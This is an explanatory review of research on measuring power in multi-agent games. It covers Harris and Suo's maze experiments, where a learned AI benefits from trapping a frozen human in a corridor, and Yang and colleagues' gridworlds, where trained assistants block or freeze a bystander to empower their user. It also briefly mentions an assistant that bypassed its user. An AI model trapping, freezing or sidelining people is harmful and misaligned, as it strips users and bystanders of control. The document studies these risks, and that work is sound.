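They also use a Traveller's Dilemma to show, less encouragingly, that goals can become almost identical while the only equilibrium stays close to the worst possible outcome. In the version above, each traveller is better off claiming slightly less than the other until both claim 2. Either could receive as much as 101, but at equilibrium each has a POWER of 2. If the airline stops transferring the 2 dollars, their goals become identical and any matching pair of claims is an equilibrium, including 100 and 100. Under the original rules, a disagreement over a few dollars is enough to remove every equilibrium but the worst. Total POWER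 at equilibrium therefore doesn't have to rise towards its maximum as goals become more similar.

Turner later posed the measurement problem as an open question, in *Question about defining alignment in simple setting*. He wanted a number that would stay the same if we rescaled one player's payoffs, which α does not. He also thought it should probably depend on the players' strategies, and could differ between Ann's alignment with Bob and Bob's with Ann. He considers the problem solved by an answer from the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. For given strategies a and b, she measures Bob's alignment with Ann as

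(u_A(a,b) − min_b′ u_A(a,b′)) / (max_b′ u_A(a,b′) − min_b′ u_A(a,b′))

The measure is 1 if Bob does the best he can for Ann and 0 if he does the worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 1 when he cooperates and 0 when he defects. The denominator is Bob's influence over Ann's reward, so the measure is undefined when he has none, as in matching pennies when Ann chooses by tossing her coin. Kosoy suggests letting Bob choose after seeing Ann's move in such cases. Her measure describes a player's behavior more than the game itself, and a defector who only wants a higher payoff scores 0, the same as a deliberate saboteur.

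Another approach splits the game into parts instead of scoring it. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes how to divide any game into a potential part, where one function tracks all the players' incentives to switch, and a harmonic part, where their incentives conflict. But the prisoner's dilemma is a pure potential game. If the function assigns 0 to mutual cooperation, 2 to a single defection and 3 to mutual defection, each change in its value equals what the switching player gains. The function leaves out the harm a defector does to the other player, so it also leaves out that player's loss of POWER.

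Stavrianos also considered bargaining, with each player's guaranteed value as the fallback if talks fail. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players can guarantee 1, so mutual cooperation gives each a surplus of 2. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product of surpluses, which here is mutual cooperation, and rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change it. He found no direct link between this solution and maximising total reward. He left four questions open: which alignment metric is the right one, how individual incentives relate to social welfare, where to draw the line between cooperative welfare and competitive bargaining, and how any of this connects to POWER scarcity.

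### IMPACT and the limits on influence

Stavrianos did prove a scarcity theorem that holds for every kind of game, but it is about influence, not POWER. In *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (2021), he fixes all the players' strategies and picks an outcome O, such as one player's reward. The IMPACT of a player's action is how much learning it changes our prediction of O, if we already know what the action was directly based on:

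I(aᵢ) = E[O | aᵢ and its direct causes] − E[O | its direct causes]

Suppose three players each toss a fair coin and O is the number of heads, so the expected value of O is 1.5. Seeing one player's coin changes this to 2 or 1, so its IMPACT is 1/2 or −1/2, with a variance of 1/4. The three variances add up to 3/4, which is the variance of O.

The theorem is that these variances can never add up to more than the variance of the outcome:

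Σ Var(I) ≤ Var(O)

The sum covers chance events as well as the players' actions. If we reveal everything that happens in causal order and update the prediction of O each time, the updates are uncorrelated and the final prediction equals O, so the variances of the updates add up to Var(O). Each IMPACT uses only part of the information available at its step, so its variance can't be larger than that of the update at that step.

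The definition includes the direct causes because a simpler version has a problem. Suppose a referee tosses a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. Players who shout "heads" always win and players who shout "tails" always lose, so by expected reward alone, shouting "heads" looks like a winning move. Turner was surprised by this reading when he commented on the post. Stavrianos replied that it gets the causal order backwards, as if the shout controlled the coin. Once we condition on the coin, the shout adds no information, so the coin has all the IMPACT and the shout has none.

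IMPACT can also be 0 for actions that matter a lot. If the three players win when the number of heads is odd, turning over any single coin reverses the result. But seeing one coin leaves the chance of winning at 1/2, so each coin has an IMPACT of 0.

Turner suggested a link with the Shapley value, which divides a team's payoff by giving each member the average of what they add over every order in which the team could assemble. Stavrianos came to suspect that IMPACT is analogous to it, but wasn't sure that his scarcity result would carry over. The two differ in the odd-heads game. If we reveal the coins in random order and credit each with the variance it explains, only the last coin gets any credit. Each coin is last a third of the time, so its Shapley share is a third of the variance, whereas its IMPACT is 0. Shapley shares calculated this way always add up to the variance of the outcome.

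Stavrianos conjectured that IMPACT corresponds to a change in POWER and hoped to use this to derive a limit on such changes. The difficulty is that IMPACT requires variation. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, nothing varies and both have an IMPACT of 0, although each has a POWER of 5 and could cut the other's POWER to 1 by defecting.

### No general theorem so far

As of late 2026, no published theorem appears to relate POWER scarcity to the similarity of players' goals across games in general. Thorstad lists follow-ups to the 2021 power-seeking theorem, but none of them establishes such a relation. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) has a theorem about one person losing power when an assistant helps someone else, but only in a particular three-party model.

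A general theorem would have to deal with the choice of equilibrium. A law about POWER at equilibrium would also be a law about the players' payoffs there, and the Traveller's Dilemma and Chicken show that those payoffs can depend only loosely on how similar the players' goals are. Harris and Suo chose not to rely on equilibria and measured how two agents' POWER varies together across the states of a simulated world.

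## Do agents with unrelated goals end up competing for power?

In the few small simulated worlds where researchers have measured POWER, agents with unrelated goals usually had opposed interests in it, meaning that positions that gave one agent more tended to give the other less. In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) put a simulated human and a simulated AI system in a maze. According to the front page of the paper's series, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, they wanted to know whether AI systems that learn faster than people will compete with us by default.

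They conclude that agents with unrelated goals do end up competing for power in these worlds. But a good part of the effect comes from how they set up the agents' goals, and it appears even when neither agent can interfere with the other.

### A human who stops learning

The human and the AI each occupy a cell on a grid. At every step both choose, at the same time, whether to stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and each can see where the other is. A state of this world is a pair of positions, one for each agent. The procedure has four steps:

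1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI.
2. Let the human learn the best policy for her reward function while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's policy, and let the AI learn the best policy for its own reward function against it.
4. Work out how much reward each agent can expect from every starting state when both follow these policies. Average the results over many pairs of reward functions.

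The random AI in step 2 represents a time before anyone has built a working one, when a person can treat its parts as features of nature. The freeze in step 3 represents a difference in learning speed. People learn much faster than evolution does, so nature seems to stand still while they adapt to it. Harris and Suo assume that people will seem just as still to an advanced AI. The freeze also means that Harris and Suo don't have to choose among several equilibria.

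With π_H for the human's policy and π_A for the AI's, the two measures are

POWER_H(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_A(s | π_H, π_A) − R_A(s)]

V_H and V_A are the discounted rewards that the two agents collect from state s onwards, and E averages over the pairs of reward functions. (The main text of the posts has a slip in the human's formula, which subtracts R_A(s). The technical appendix has the version above. The slip makes no difference to the numbers, because both agents' rewards average 1/2.)

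The AI's POWER is a best-response value, like the one Stavrianos and Turner use. The human's POWER is instead the value she actually gets from a policy that was best against a randomly moving AI. That policy may be a poor one against the AI she now faces, so she might get more by adapting.

This difference makes the two extreme cases easy to work out. If the agents' rewards add up to 1 in every state, their POWER also adds up to 1 in every state, however badly the human plays, so the correlation between their POWER values is −1. If the agents have identical rewards, they receive the same amount at every step, so their POWER is identical and the correlation is 1. Both results can be derived without experiments, but the experiments can show where unrelated goals fall between them.

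### Nine cells

The first two-agent world is a 3×3 grid. Each agent can be in any of the nine cells, so there are 81 joint states. The agents can share a cell and pass through each other. Each joint state has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the other states.

Three of the 81 states show the pattern. The table ranks them by how much POWER the human has in each.

| Human's position | AI's position | Rank with identical rewards | Rank with unrelated rewards |
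|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | 1 | 2 |
| Centre | Corner | 2 | 1 |
| Corner | Corner | 3 | 3 |

The human always does better in the centre than in a corner, because she has more cells within reach. The AI's goal determines whether she also benefits from having it in the centre. An AI that shares her goal will use its extra options on her behalf. With such an AI, she has slightly more POWER in the top left corner with the AI in the centre (0.9206) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.9139). She gains more from the AI's freedom of movement than from her own, presumably because the AI has adapted to her but she has not adapted to it.

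When the two agents' rewards are unrelated, the human has the least POWER where the AI has the most options. The AI has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the least when it is in a corner, and the human's position hardly affects the AI's POWER. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5.

The two agents' rewards are uncorrelated, but their POWER is negatively correlated. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default, and take it to mean that the agents will, on average, compete.

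### Why agents that can't touch each other conflict

Although the agents can walk through each other, they still have something to compete over because each combination of their positions has its own reward. The human might get 0.9 for standing in the centre while the AI is in the top left corner, but 0.1 if the AI is one cell to the right of that corner. When the AI moves, the human's reward changes for every cell she could go to. The agents' goals are "unrelated" in the sense that they are statistically independent, but each agent's reward depends as much on the other's position as on its own.

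Suppose instead that each agent's reward depended only on its own position. Neither agent could then affect the other, so each agent's POWER would depend only on its own cell. Since the 81 states contain every combination of the two cells equally often, the correlation would be exactly 0, even if both agents had the same reward for each cell. So without collisions, the correlation is negative only because each agent's reward also depends on the other's position.

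That may be a fair assumption about people and advanced AI. People care about the state of the world well beyond their own bodies, and an AI acting on a large scale would change much of it. But the experiments build in this mutual concern at full strength, and the effect would presumably be weaker if agents cared mostly about their own situations.

A small calculation shows where the negative number comes from. Suppose both agents care only about the next step (the limit as γ approaches 0) and the human has two cells to choose from.

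If the AI has only one possible move, the human chooses the better of two joint states and gets 2/3 on average. If the AI has two possible moves, each cell she can choose could lead to either of two joint states. Her policy treats the AI's moves as equally likely, so she picks the cell with the better average. Averages of two draws vary less than single draws, so choosing the better one gains her less, and her average result falls to 37/60, or about 0.62.

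The AI is in a stronger position because the human's policy is frozen, so the AI knows where she will go and can take the best of its own options. That gives it 1/2 with one option and 2/3 with two, however many options she has. Harris and Suo similarly explain that the AI is indifferent to the human's position because it can exploit her fixed policy almost perfectly.

| AI's options | Human's POWER, unrelated goals | AI's POWER, unrelated goals | Either agent's POWER, identical goals |
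|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

We can do the same for the whole 3×3 grid, assuming each agent can stay put or step into any adjoining cell. The human's POWER is about 0.69 with her in the centre and the AI in a corner, 0.65 with both in the centre, and 0.64 with both in corners, the same order Harris and Suo found. The correlation is about −0.6, close to their −0.5.

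In this one-step version, the human does exactly as well after the AI learns as she did before. Its goal is unrelated to hers, so over many possible goals its choices are effectively random from her point of view. She has less POWER when the AI has more options only because the AI is then harder to predict. "Competition" seems too strong a word for that, although the unpredictability still leaves her worse off.

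The effect also depends on rewards being uniformly distributed. Suppose that only one joint state in a hundred is worth 1 to an agent and the rest are worth nothing. When the AI gets a second option, the human's two cells lead to twice as many joint states. This makes her about twice as likely to have a rewarding state within reach, but the AI is only half as likely to move where she needs it. The two changes almost cancel, so her POWER falls only from 0.0199 to 0.0198, while the AI's rises from 0.01 to 0.0199. On the 3×3 grid, the one-step correlation shrinks from −0.6 to about −0.05.

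Harris and Suo propose studying other reward distributions in future work, because real-world rewards are sparser and often follow power laws. The calculation suggests that sparse rewards nearly remove the misalignment for short-sighted agents. It doesn't show what happens when agents plan many steps ahead.

### How similar do the goals have to be?

If the correlation between the agents' POWER is −0.5 for unrelated goals and 1 for identical goals, it must reach zero at some degree of similarity in between. Harris and Suo looked for that point by giving both agents the same reward function with probability β and otherwise drawing two unrelated ones. The correlation between the agents' rewards is therefore β.

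On the 3×3 grid, the POWER correlation rose from about −0.5 at β = 0 to zero at about β = 0.2. Between these values, the agents' POWER was still negatively correlated even though their goals were somewhat alike. Harris and Suo conclude that someone who wants to avoid a conflict over POWER must actively work to align the AI's goals with their own.

Under this scheme, an agent's POWER in any state is the weighted average of its POWER when the goals are unrelated and its POWER when they are identical. In the one-step example, the AI's second option lowers the human's POWER by 3/60 in the unrelated case and raises it by 7/60 in the identical case. These effects cancel when 7β = 3(1 − β), which is at β = 0.3.

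Harris and Suo point out that the shape of the curve depends strongly on how they mixed the two cases. They also warn that correlation is a poor measure of alignment, because the AI's highest rewards might coincide with the human's lowest even when the overall correlation is high.

Two goals can be highly correlated even when the AI's favourite states are among the worst for the human. Suppose the AI's reward in each state is r, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the human's reward is r + 0.01, unless r is above 0.99, when it is r − 0.99. The correlation between the rewards is 0.94, but the AI's favourite hundredth of states are the human's least favourite hundredth. In a world with 961 joint states, the AI's favourite state is almost certain to be one that the human ranks near the bottom, and an AI that could bring about any state would choose it. The figure of 0.2 comes from one way of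 mixing goals on one small grid, so we can't read it as the amount of alignment that people need.

### A larger world with walls

The next experiments used a maze on a 7×7 grid with 31 open cells. Harris first measured the POWER of a single agent in it. For a very short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01), POWER was lowest at the dead ends, higher in the corridors and highest at the junctions, which all had about the same POWER. For a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle, from which the agent could get anywhere fairly quickly. Harris thought this hinted at competition, since several far-sighted agents might want the same central cells.

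With two agents who can share a cell, the maze has 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. Harris and Suo used only unrelated goals here. They ran the experiment for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted ones, and then ran both again with a rule that the agents may not occupy the same cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 states. The POWER correlations were:

| | Agents can overlap | Agents can't overlap |
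|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative, so the 3×3 result wasn't specific to that grid. When the agents could overlap, the far-sighted pair were less opposed than the short-sighted pair, the reverse of what the single-agent results suggested. Two agents can both want the middle of the maze without conflict if they can share a cell.

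At γ = 0.1, the next step carries 90% of the weight in POWER, so the one-step calculation should come close. In one pair of states with the human in the same place, her POWER falls from 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor with three options to 0.653 when it is at a junction with four. The one-step calculation gives 0.67 and 0.65 for a human who has four options.

Forbidding overlap reverses the order of these two states. When the AI is in the corridor, it is next to the human and blocks her way, so her POWER drops from 0.680 to 0.640. When the AI is at the junction, it is further away and her POWER barely changes (0.651).

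The AI also loses POWER when the two agents are adjacent, because it is blocked too. Both agents therefore have an interest in keeping apart. The adjacent states, which are bad for both, partly offset the states that are good for one and bad for the other, which explains why the correlation for short-sighted agents moves from −0.54 to −0.45. Harris and Suo describe the agents as collaborating to avoid each other, although the agents have no agreement to do so.

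### Trapping the human in a corridor

For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor at the upper right, and an agent at its entrance can trap the other inside. When the human was in either of the corridor's two cells and the AI was positioned to trap her, her POWER was much lower and the AI's was at its highest. These states are few, but they helped lower the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45.

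Harris and Suo found the cause by looking at the maps of POWER, but they don't explain in detail why an AI with a randomly drawn goal should benefit when the human is trapped. It probably benefits because its rewards depend on her position as well as its own. Normally the AI can choose only its own position, but if it can hold her in the corridor, it also has some control over hers, and so has more joint states to choose from. Her training probably makes this easier. She learned her policy beside an AI that moved at random and would soon have moved out of the way, so she had no reason to learn to avoid a lasting blockade.

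A reader asked Harris about a bargaining tactic in which a car buyer publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000. The buyer has fewer options but seems to have gained power over the seller. Harris replied that the corridor was an example of this kind of strategy. To trap the human, the AI has to stand at the mouth of the corridor and give up its own freedom of movement. Its POWER was higher a couple of steps away, where it could still choose whether to trap the human, than at the mouth. In Harris's reading, the AI values being able to trap the human but would rather keep its own options than do it.

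We should expect this of POWER, since it averages over many goals. The blockade is worthwhile for only some goals, and for the others the AI is better off elsewhere. An AI with one particular goal might go straight to the corridor and stay there.

The option to trap the human also appeared quite suddenly as the agents became more far-sighted. Positions near the corridor visibly increased the AI's POWER only once γ was somewhere above about 0.9. This surprised Harris and Suo, though they call the observation anecdotal and don't show the data.

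Some of the suddenness comes from the discount factor itself. The share of POWER that comes from rewards more than ten steps ahead is γ¹⁰, which is almost zero at γ = 0.1, 35% at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 0.99. A blockade takes time to set up and helps the agent only if it lasts, so an agent has little use for one until most of what it cares about lies well in the future. Measurements at more closely spaced values of γ would be needed to tell whether this produces a true jump or only a steep climb. The suddenness matters to anyone who hopes to get early warning of such behaviour by testing less far-sighted systems, because in this maze those tests would have shown no sign of it.

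### What the frozen human leaves out

The clearest weakness is that the human never adapts. Real people would notice that they were being shut in corridors, but she learns her policy before the AI exists and keeps to it afterwards.

The negative correlation doesn't depend on the AI being the fast learner. If we swap the roles in the one-step calculation, so that the AI is frozen and the human adapts to it, the correlation stays the same, but the human exploits the AI instead of the reverse. If both agents kept adapting, we would again have to choose among equilibria, and the experiments don't show what would happen in that case.

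For the same reason, the definition is of little use for evenly matched players. A reader asked how it would apply to chess or Go, where strong players value positions that let them respond to whatever the opponent does. Harris answered that this was a weakness. The closest case he could offer was a human playing against a superintelligent AI, where the players are not evenly matched. He suspected that if one player moved at random, the other's POWER would be highest in positions with many available moves.

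Another reader doubted that shared goals are enough for harmony. Two agents might want to build exactly the same house but be unable to tell what the other is thinking. Each might worry that the house will go wrong without it, gather resources to protect itself, and end up fighting the other over them. Harris called this another weakness of the model. The AI has perfect information about the human's policy while it trains, and the human never considers that there might be an AI, so neither has reason to suspect the other. The perfect correlation for identical goals is a mathematical fact about this set-up, and it doesn't show that agents who are uncertain of each other will avoid conflict. The file-deleting assistant, for example, had the same goal as its user and still bypassed her.

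A single correlation can also hide conflicts. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing the video game *Minecraft*. Their POWER correlation may be positive overall, because each benefits from what the other builds, but if one of them mines a block of gold, the other can't have it. A strong negative correlation can also overstate how often the agents would be at odds, because it counts every state equally, including ones that both agents would leave at once.

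### From measured POWER to claims about AI

The experiments measure how much POWER each state offers and compare the two agents' figures, but none of them tests whether agents seek POWER. Testing that would require following agents with particular goals to see whether they head for high-POWER states. Harris suggested doing this by plotting an agent's POWER along its path. He expected it to rise as the agent moves to a junction and then fall as it goes on to its goal, since an agent that has arrived has no more use for its other options.

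Gladstone presented the work in stronger terms. Jeremie Harris called it "the first experimental demonstration of power-seeking in AI" in *New Research*, the introduction to a podcast interview with his co-founder, Edouard Harris. He added that preventing competition between people and advanced AI might require designing these systems with extreme precision. The experiments don't support either statement very well. Edouard Harris and Suo didn't observe any agent seeking power, and on the one grid where they varied the similarity of the goals, a reward correlation of 0.2 was enough to bring the POWER correlation to zero.

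Harris and Suo write in their posts that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples and that their work falls far short of a comprehensive study. They ran hundreds of experiments and had room to describe only a handful. They consider the results existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often. They believe misalignment by default is fairly robust, but they say they could be wrong and that it would be good news if they were.

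All the two-agent results they report start from an AI that moves uniformly at random while the human learns. In their early, unpublished tests, this choice affected the results fairly strongly. When the AI instead followed a fixed, predictable rule, the human was generally less able to cope with the optimised AI afterwards. This makes sense, because she had practised with only one kind of behaviour. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on a choice with no obvious real-world counterpart, which is a reason for caution.

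### Checking the results

In October 2022, Gladstone released the code for these experiments as a free toolkit called POWERplay, which estimates POWER in single-agent worlds and in two-agent worlds like those described here. Harris says that it can reproduce every figure in the series, and that a graduate student with some Python experience should be able to start reproducing them within an hour and have new results within a week. The download also includes results from earlier runs for comparison.

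Rerunning the code would catch errors in the calculations, but it would use the same frozen human and the same uniform rewards over joint states. A more informative test would change those assumptions one at a time, for example by making rewards sparse or having each agent care mostly about its own position. POWERplay seems well suited to this, since users can define their own worlds and policies. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a systematic study of this kind. The later gridworld experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* study a different problem, in which a bystander loses power when an AI helps somebody else.

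## Can helping one person reduce another person's power?

An AI assistant can reduce a bystander's power by helping somebody else. Suppose a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms. The other teams lose options, even though the assistant isn't trying to hinder them and may have no information about what they need the rooms for. Unlike the AI in Harris and Suo's mazes, which had goals of its own, this assistant aims only to help its user.

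The conference abstract *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies this problem in simulated worlds, focusing on assistants for people who need care. A carer often wants to increase a person's general independence rather than help with one particular task. An assistant could attempt this by maximising the person's empowerment, which doesn't require guessing their goals. But homes and hospitals contain other people, and Yang and her colleagues point out that earlier work on such assistants assumed that they help one person in isolation. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a theorem and tests on randomly generated layouts.

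### A user, a bystander and an assistant

The model is a Markov game between a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander follow fixed policies. Only the assistant learns, and it can't observe either person's goal.

Yang and her colleagues measure each person's influence by effective empowerment over a horizon of H steps:

E(s) = I(A; S_H | s)

As before, A is the person's next H actions, S_H is the state H steps later, and I is mutual information. Ordinary empowerment takes the maximum over all ways of acting, while effective empowerment uses one particular way of acting.

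For example, suppose the bystander stands in a hallway and is equally likely to step left, step right or stay put. With a horizon of one step, her three actions lead to three different positions, which gives her about 1.58 bits. If a box blocks the way to the right, stepping right and staying put both leave her where she is, and she has only about 0.92 bits. If boxes block both sides, all three actions leave her where she is, and she has 0 bits.

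To score a whole episode, Yang and colleagues add up a person's effective empowerment at every step, with later steps counting for less. Call the bystander's total J_B. Her disempowerment is the difference between her total with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, and her total with the trained one:

D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(trained)

If D_B is positive, the trained assistant disempowers her.

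This measure can detect losses that don't appear in a list of reachable places. Suppose the assistant opens and shuts a door between two rooms on its own schedule and moves the bystander through it. She still gets to both rooms, but her choices no longer determine which one she is in. But like ordinary empowerment, the measure counts options that are useless for every goal. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* rejects empowerment as a measure of lost power, because a difference in bits doesn't measure how much less a person can get of what she wants.

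The definition also doesn't fully match the experiments. It uses the policies that people actually follow, which may be predictable. If the bystander always takes the same route to a known goal, her actions carry no information, and her effective empowerment is 0 with or without a box nearby. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of this. If someone pursues a goal deterministically and we know the goal, their actions generate no further information.

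In their experiments, Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating empowerment from simulated runs in which everyone moves at random. The estimate therefore depends on where the people and boxes are at that moment, not on what the trained assistant would do next. An assistant that waited beside a hallway and blocked it only when the bystander came near might look fairly harmless until then.

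### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about actions that help the user and hurt the bystander. Each action's effect, relative to the reference assistant, includes both the immediate change and later empowerment. An action is a local tradeoff if the user gains at least δ_U > 0 and the bystander loses at least δ_B > 0.

Let η be how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant would, added up over the states it visits and discounted over time. Let ε be the most that the bystander gains from everything else the trained assistant does. Then

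if η δ_B > ε, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander.

For instance, if the trained assistant makes five extra tradeoffs and the bystander loses at least 2 bits in each, she loses at least 10 bits in total. If she gains at most 6 bits elsewhere, she is worse off overall.

The assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, because they require the assistant to harm the bystander often and to make up for only part of the harm. The user's gain, δ_U, doesn't appear in the inequality, so the argument would also work for an assistant that harmed the bystander and helped nobody. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why an assistant would choose harmful actions to help its user.

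The condition on gains also needs careful reading. Suppose an assistant decides whether to open a gate. If the gate stays shut, both people have 0 bits. Once the gate is open, the assistant can share the space behind it, which gives the bystander 10 bits, or reserve most of the space for the user, which gives the bystander 1. The reference assistant never opens the gate, though it would share the space if it found the gate open. The trained assistant opens the gate and reserves most of the space for the user.

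The bystander ends up with 1 bit instead of 0, so she is better off, even though the second decision leaves her with 9 bits fewer than sharing would have. If we count her gain from the first decision as the 1 bit she ends up with, the loss of 9 exceeds the gain, and the inequality wrongly implies that she is worse off overall. We have to count the opening of the gate as a gain of 10 bits, the amount she would have had if the assistant had followed the reference policy from then on. The theorem then holds, but it amounts to subtracting her losses from her gains.

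Turner and colleagues use the symmetries of an environment to derive what an optimal agent tends to do in it. A comparable theorem about assistants would start from the layout of a world and the assistant's objective, and show that the best way to help the user usually reduces the bystander's power. Yang and colleagues come closest when they consider bottlenecks, such as a narrow passage that the assistant can open or close. A bottleneck makes it possible to trade the bystander's power for the user's, but the assistant still has to choose that trade.

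### Four assistants in a small grid

The researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, to test whether trained assistants make such choices. The user and the bystander each get 1 point for reaching a goal cell, which then reappears somewhere else. Their rewards are independent, so neither gains directly from the other's failure. Boxes can block either of them, but the assistant can move the boxes.

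They tested assistants with four sets of abilities, starting with an example layout for each. In all four examples, the bystander lost empowerment as the assistant learned:

| What the assistant can do | How the bystander lost influence |
|---|---|
| Push or pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box across the exit of her hallway and left it there |
| Only push boxes next to it | It did about as much damage, and had no way to pull a box back |
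| Move any box from a distance | It rearranged the boxes, though it had no body that could block her |
| Move any box from a distance, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze her, and did so more often as training went on |

In the first example, the harm to the bystander was unnecessary. Yang and colleagues note that the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. Since the assistant's reward depended only on the user's empowerment, it had no incentive to choose the harmless action, or to come back later and clear the hallway. The harm therefore came from leaving the bystander out of the reward rather than from a conflict between her interests and the user's.

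The assistant that could freeze the bystander is a more worrying case. Its objective didn't mention her, but it learned to freeze her because doing so increased the user's empowerment. The user's empowerment and the bystander's losses both rose with the number of freezes.

### From 27% to 96%

Examples like these show only that disempowerment can happen. To see how common it is, Yang and her colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a 5-by-5 grid. They combined the four sets of abilities with two objectives. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, while the other inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it.

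The share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered varied with the assistant's abilities and objective. It was highest, at 96%, for an assistant that inferred the user's goal, and lowest, at 27%, for one that maximised the user's empowerment. Both of these assistants could move any box and freeze the bystander.

This difference probably arises because the assistants have different uses for spare turns. An assistant that knows where the user is going needs to clear only one route. It can then use its turns to freeze the bystander, which doesn't hinder the user if the bystander is off the route and may stop her from wandering onto it. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment can instead use those turns to open up more of the grid, and the bystander can use much of that extra space too. Freezing the bystander can also reduce the user's empowerment, because she becomes an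 obstacle that won't move for four steps, and a blocked cell can lower empowerment even if the user has no reason to go there.

This explanation fits the results, but confirming it would require a record of each assistant's actions. It also has to account for the example layout, where an empowerment-maximising assistant did learn to freeze the bystander. Freezing evidently helps the assistant maximise empowerment in some layouts but not in most.

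Greater ability therefore doesn't always lead to more harm. An assistant that can only push boxes may have to choose between leaving the user stuck and making a mess it can't undo. One that can also pull boxes can put them back, and one that works from a distance can't block a hallway with its own body. Each added ability gives the assistant new ways to help without doing harm and new ways to do harm, and its objective affects which it uses.

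The percentages don't estimate how often assistants disempower bystanders in general, because the procedure that generated the layouts placed the user where boxes could trap them, giving the assistant a way to help. The 5-by-5 grid is also small, so whatever frees one person tends to be close to the other. The percentages count layouts, so a slight loss of power is treated the same as a severe one.

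### Why 106 layouts out of 110 is a different result

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues found disempowerment in 106 of 110 layouts, also 96%. They made all 110 from one layout, which they had designed by hand for the assistant that can push and pull boxes, by varying only the positions of the goals and a key. Every layout therefore had the same narrow hallway and started with the user trapped in a corner, so the 110 were not a random sample of grids.

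The four exceptions all had a goal in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box to where it would block the way. So the experiment shows that, in this one layout, disempowerment hardly depends on what the two people want. It can't show how common such layouts are. The researchers say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, and that they designed the layouts by hand because it doesn't occur in every layout.

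They counted a layout as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five and the last five rounds of training. This rule sets no minimum size for the fall, which matters for their remedy, discussed below.

### Giving the bystander a share

The simplest remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 2025 conference abstract, Yang and colleagues said that extensions of this kind let an assistant empower one person without harming another. In the fuller experiments, they report that joint empowerment reduces disempowerment but also lowers the user's reward.

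They tested the remedy on the 106 layouts where helping the user alone had disempowered the bystander. Her empowerment now rose during training in about half of them. (The main text gives 52%, but an appendix counts 51 rises and 55 falls, or 48%.) In the layouts with a rise, she ended up 2.08% above the level with a random assistant. In the others she was 0.59% below it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. More than half of the layouts still count as disempowering under the rule, but the remedy removed most of the harm.

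With the joint assistant, the user got significantly less reward than with an assistant devoted to them alone, and the bystander got significantly more. But in the original hand-designed layout, both people did better with the joint assistant than with a random one.

Some of the user's loss may arise because a sum rewards the assistant for making the bystander better off than she was before, and not only for avoiding harm to her. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) had already separated these two aims. It adds other agents' expected future reward to the assistant's own, weighting each party's reward by a "caring coefficient". In one version, the assistant loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

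A made-up example shows what this could change if we applied it to empowerment. Suppose the bystander has 2 bits at the start:

| Assistant's choice | User's bits | Bystander's bits | Sum | Sum, counting at most 2 bits for the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the hallway | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Step aside | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Help mainly the bystander | 2 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 4 |

An assistant that maximises only the user's power blocks the hallway, while one that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's power neglects the user to help the bystander. With the cap on the bystander's bits of power, the assistant steps aside, and the user loses half a bit.

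The cap doesn't always protect the bystander. If blocking the hallway gave the user 6 bits, the capped sum would be 7, and the assistant would block it. Doubling the weight on the bystander would make the assistant step aside again, since stepping aside would score 8.5 and blocking 8. Someone still has to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up for each bit the bystander keeps. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also consider basing the added reward on whoever would be worst off, which would stop gains to one bystander from making up for losses to another.

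Their method relies on probabilities for what the other agents value, which Yang's assistant doesn't have. To use joint empowerment, the assistant doesn't need to know anyone's goals, but it does need to know what actions the bystander can take. Yang and colleagues expect this requirement to become unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

### Random assistants and people who never adapt

The choice of reference assistant affects who counts as disempowered. A random assistant pushes boxes around and may wander into the hallway, so using it as the reference differs from using no assistant. Suppose the bystander has 3 bits with no assistant, 2 with a random one and 2.5 with a trained one. The trained assistant leaves her with half a bit more than the random one would, but half a bit less than she would have with no assistant. In other layouts, a random assistant might clear her way by chance,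 which would make the trained one look worse. Reporting both comparisons would show how much each rate depends on this choice.

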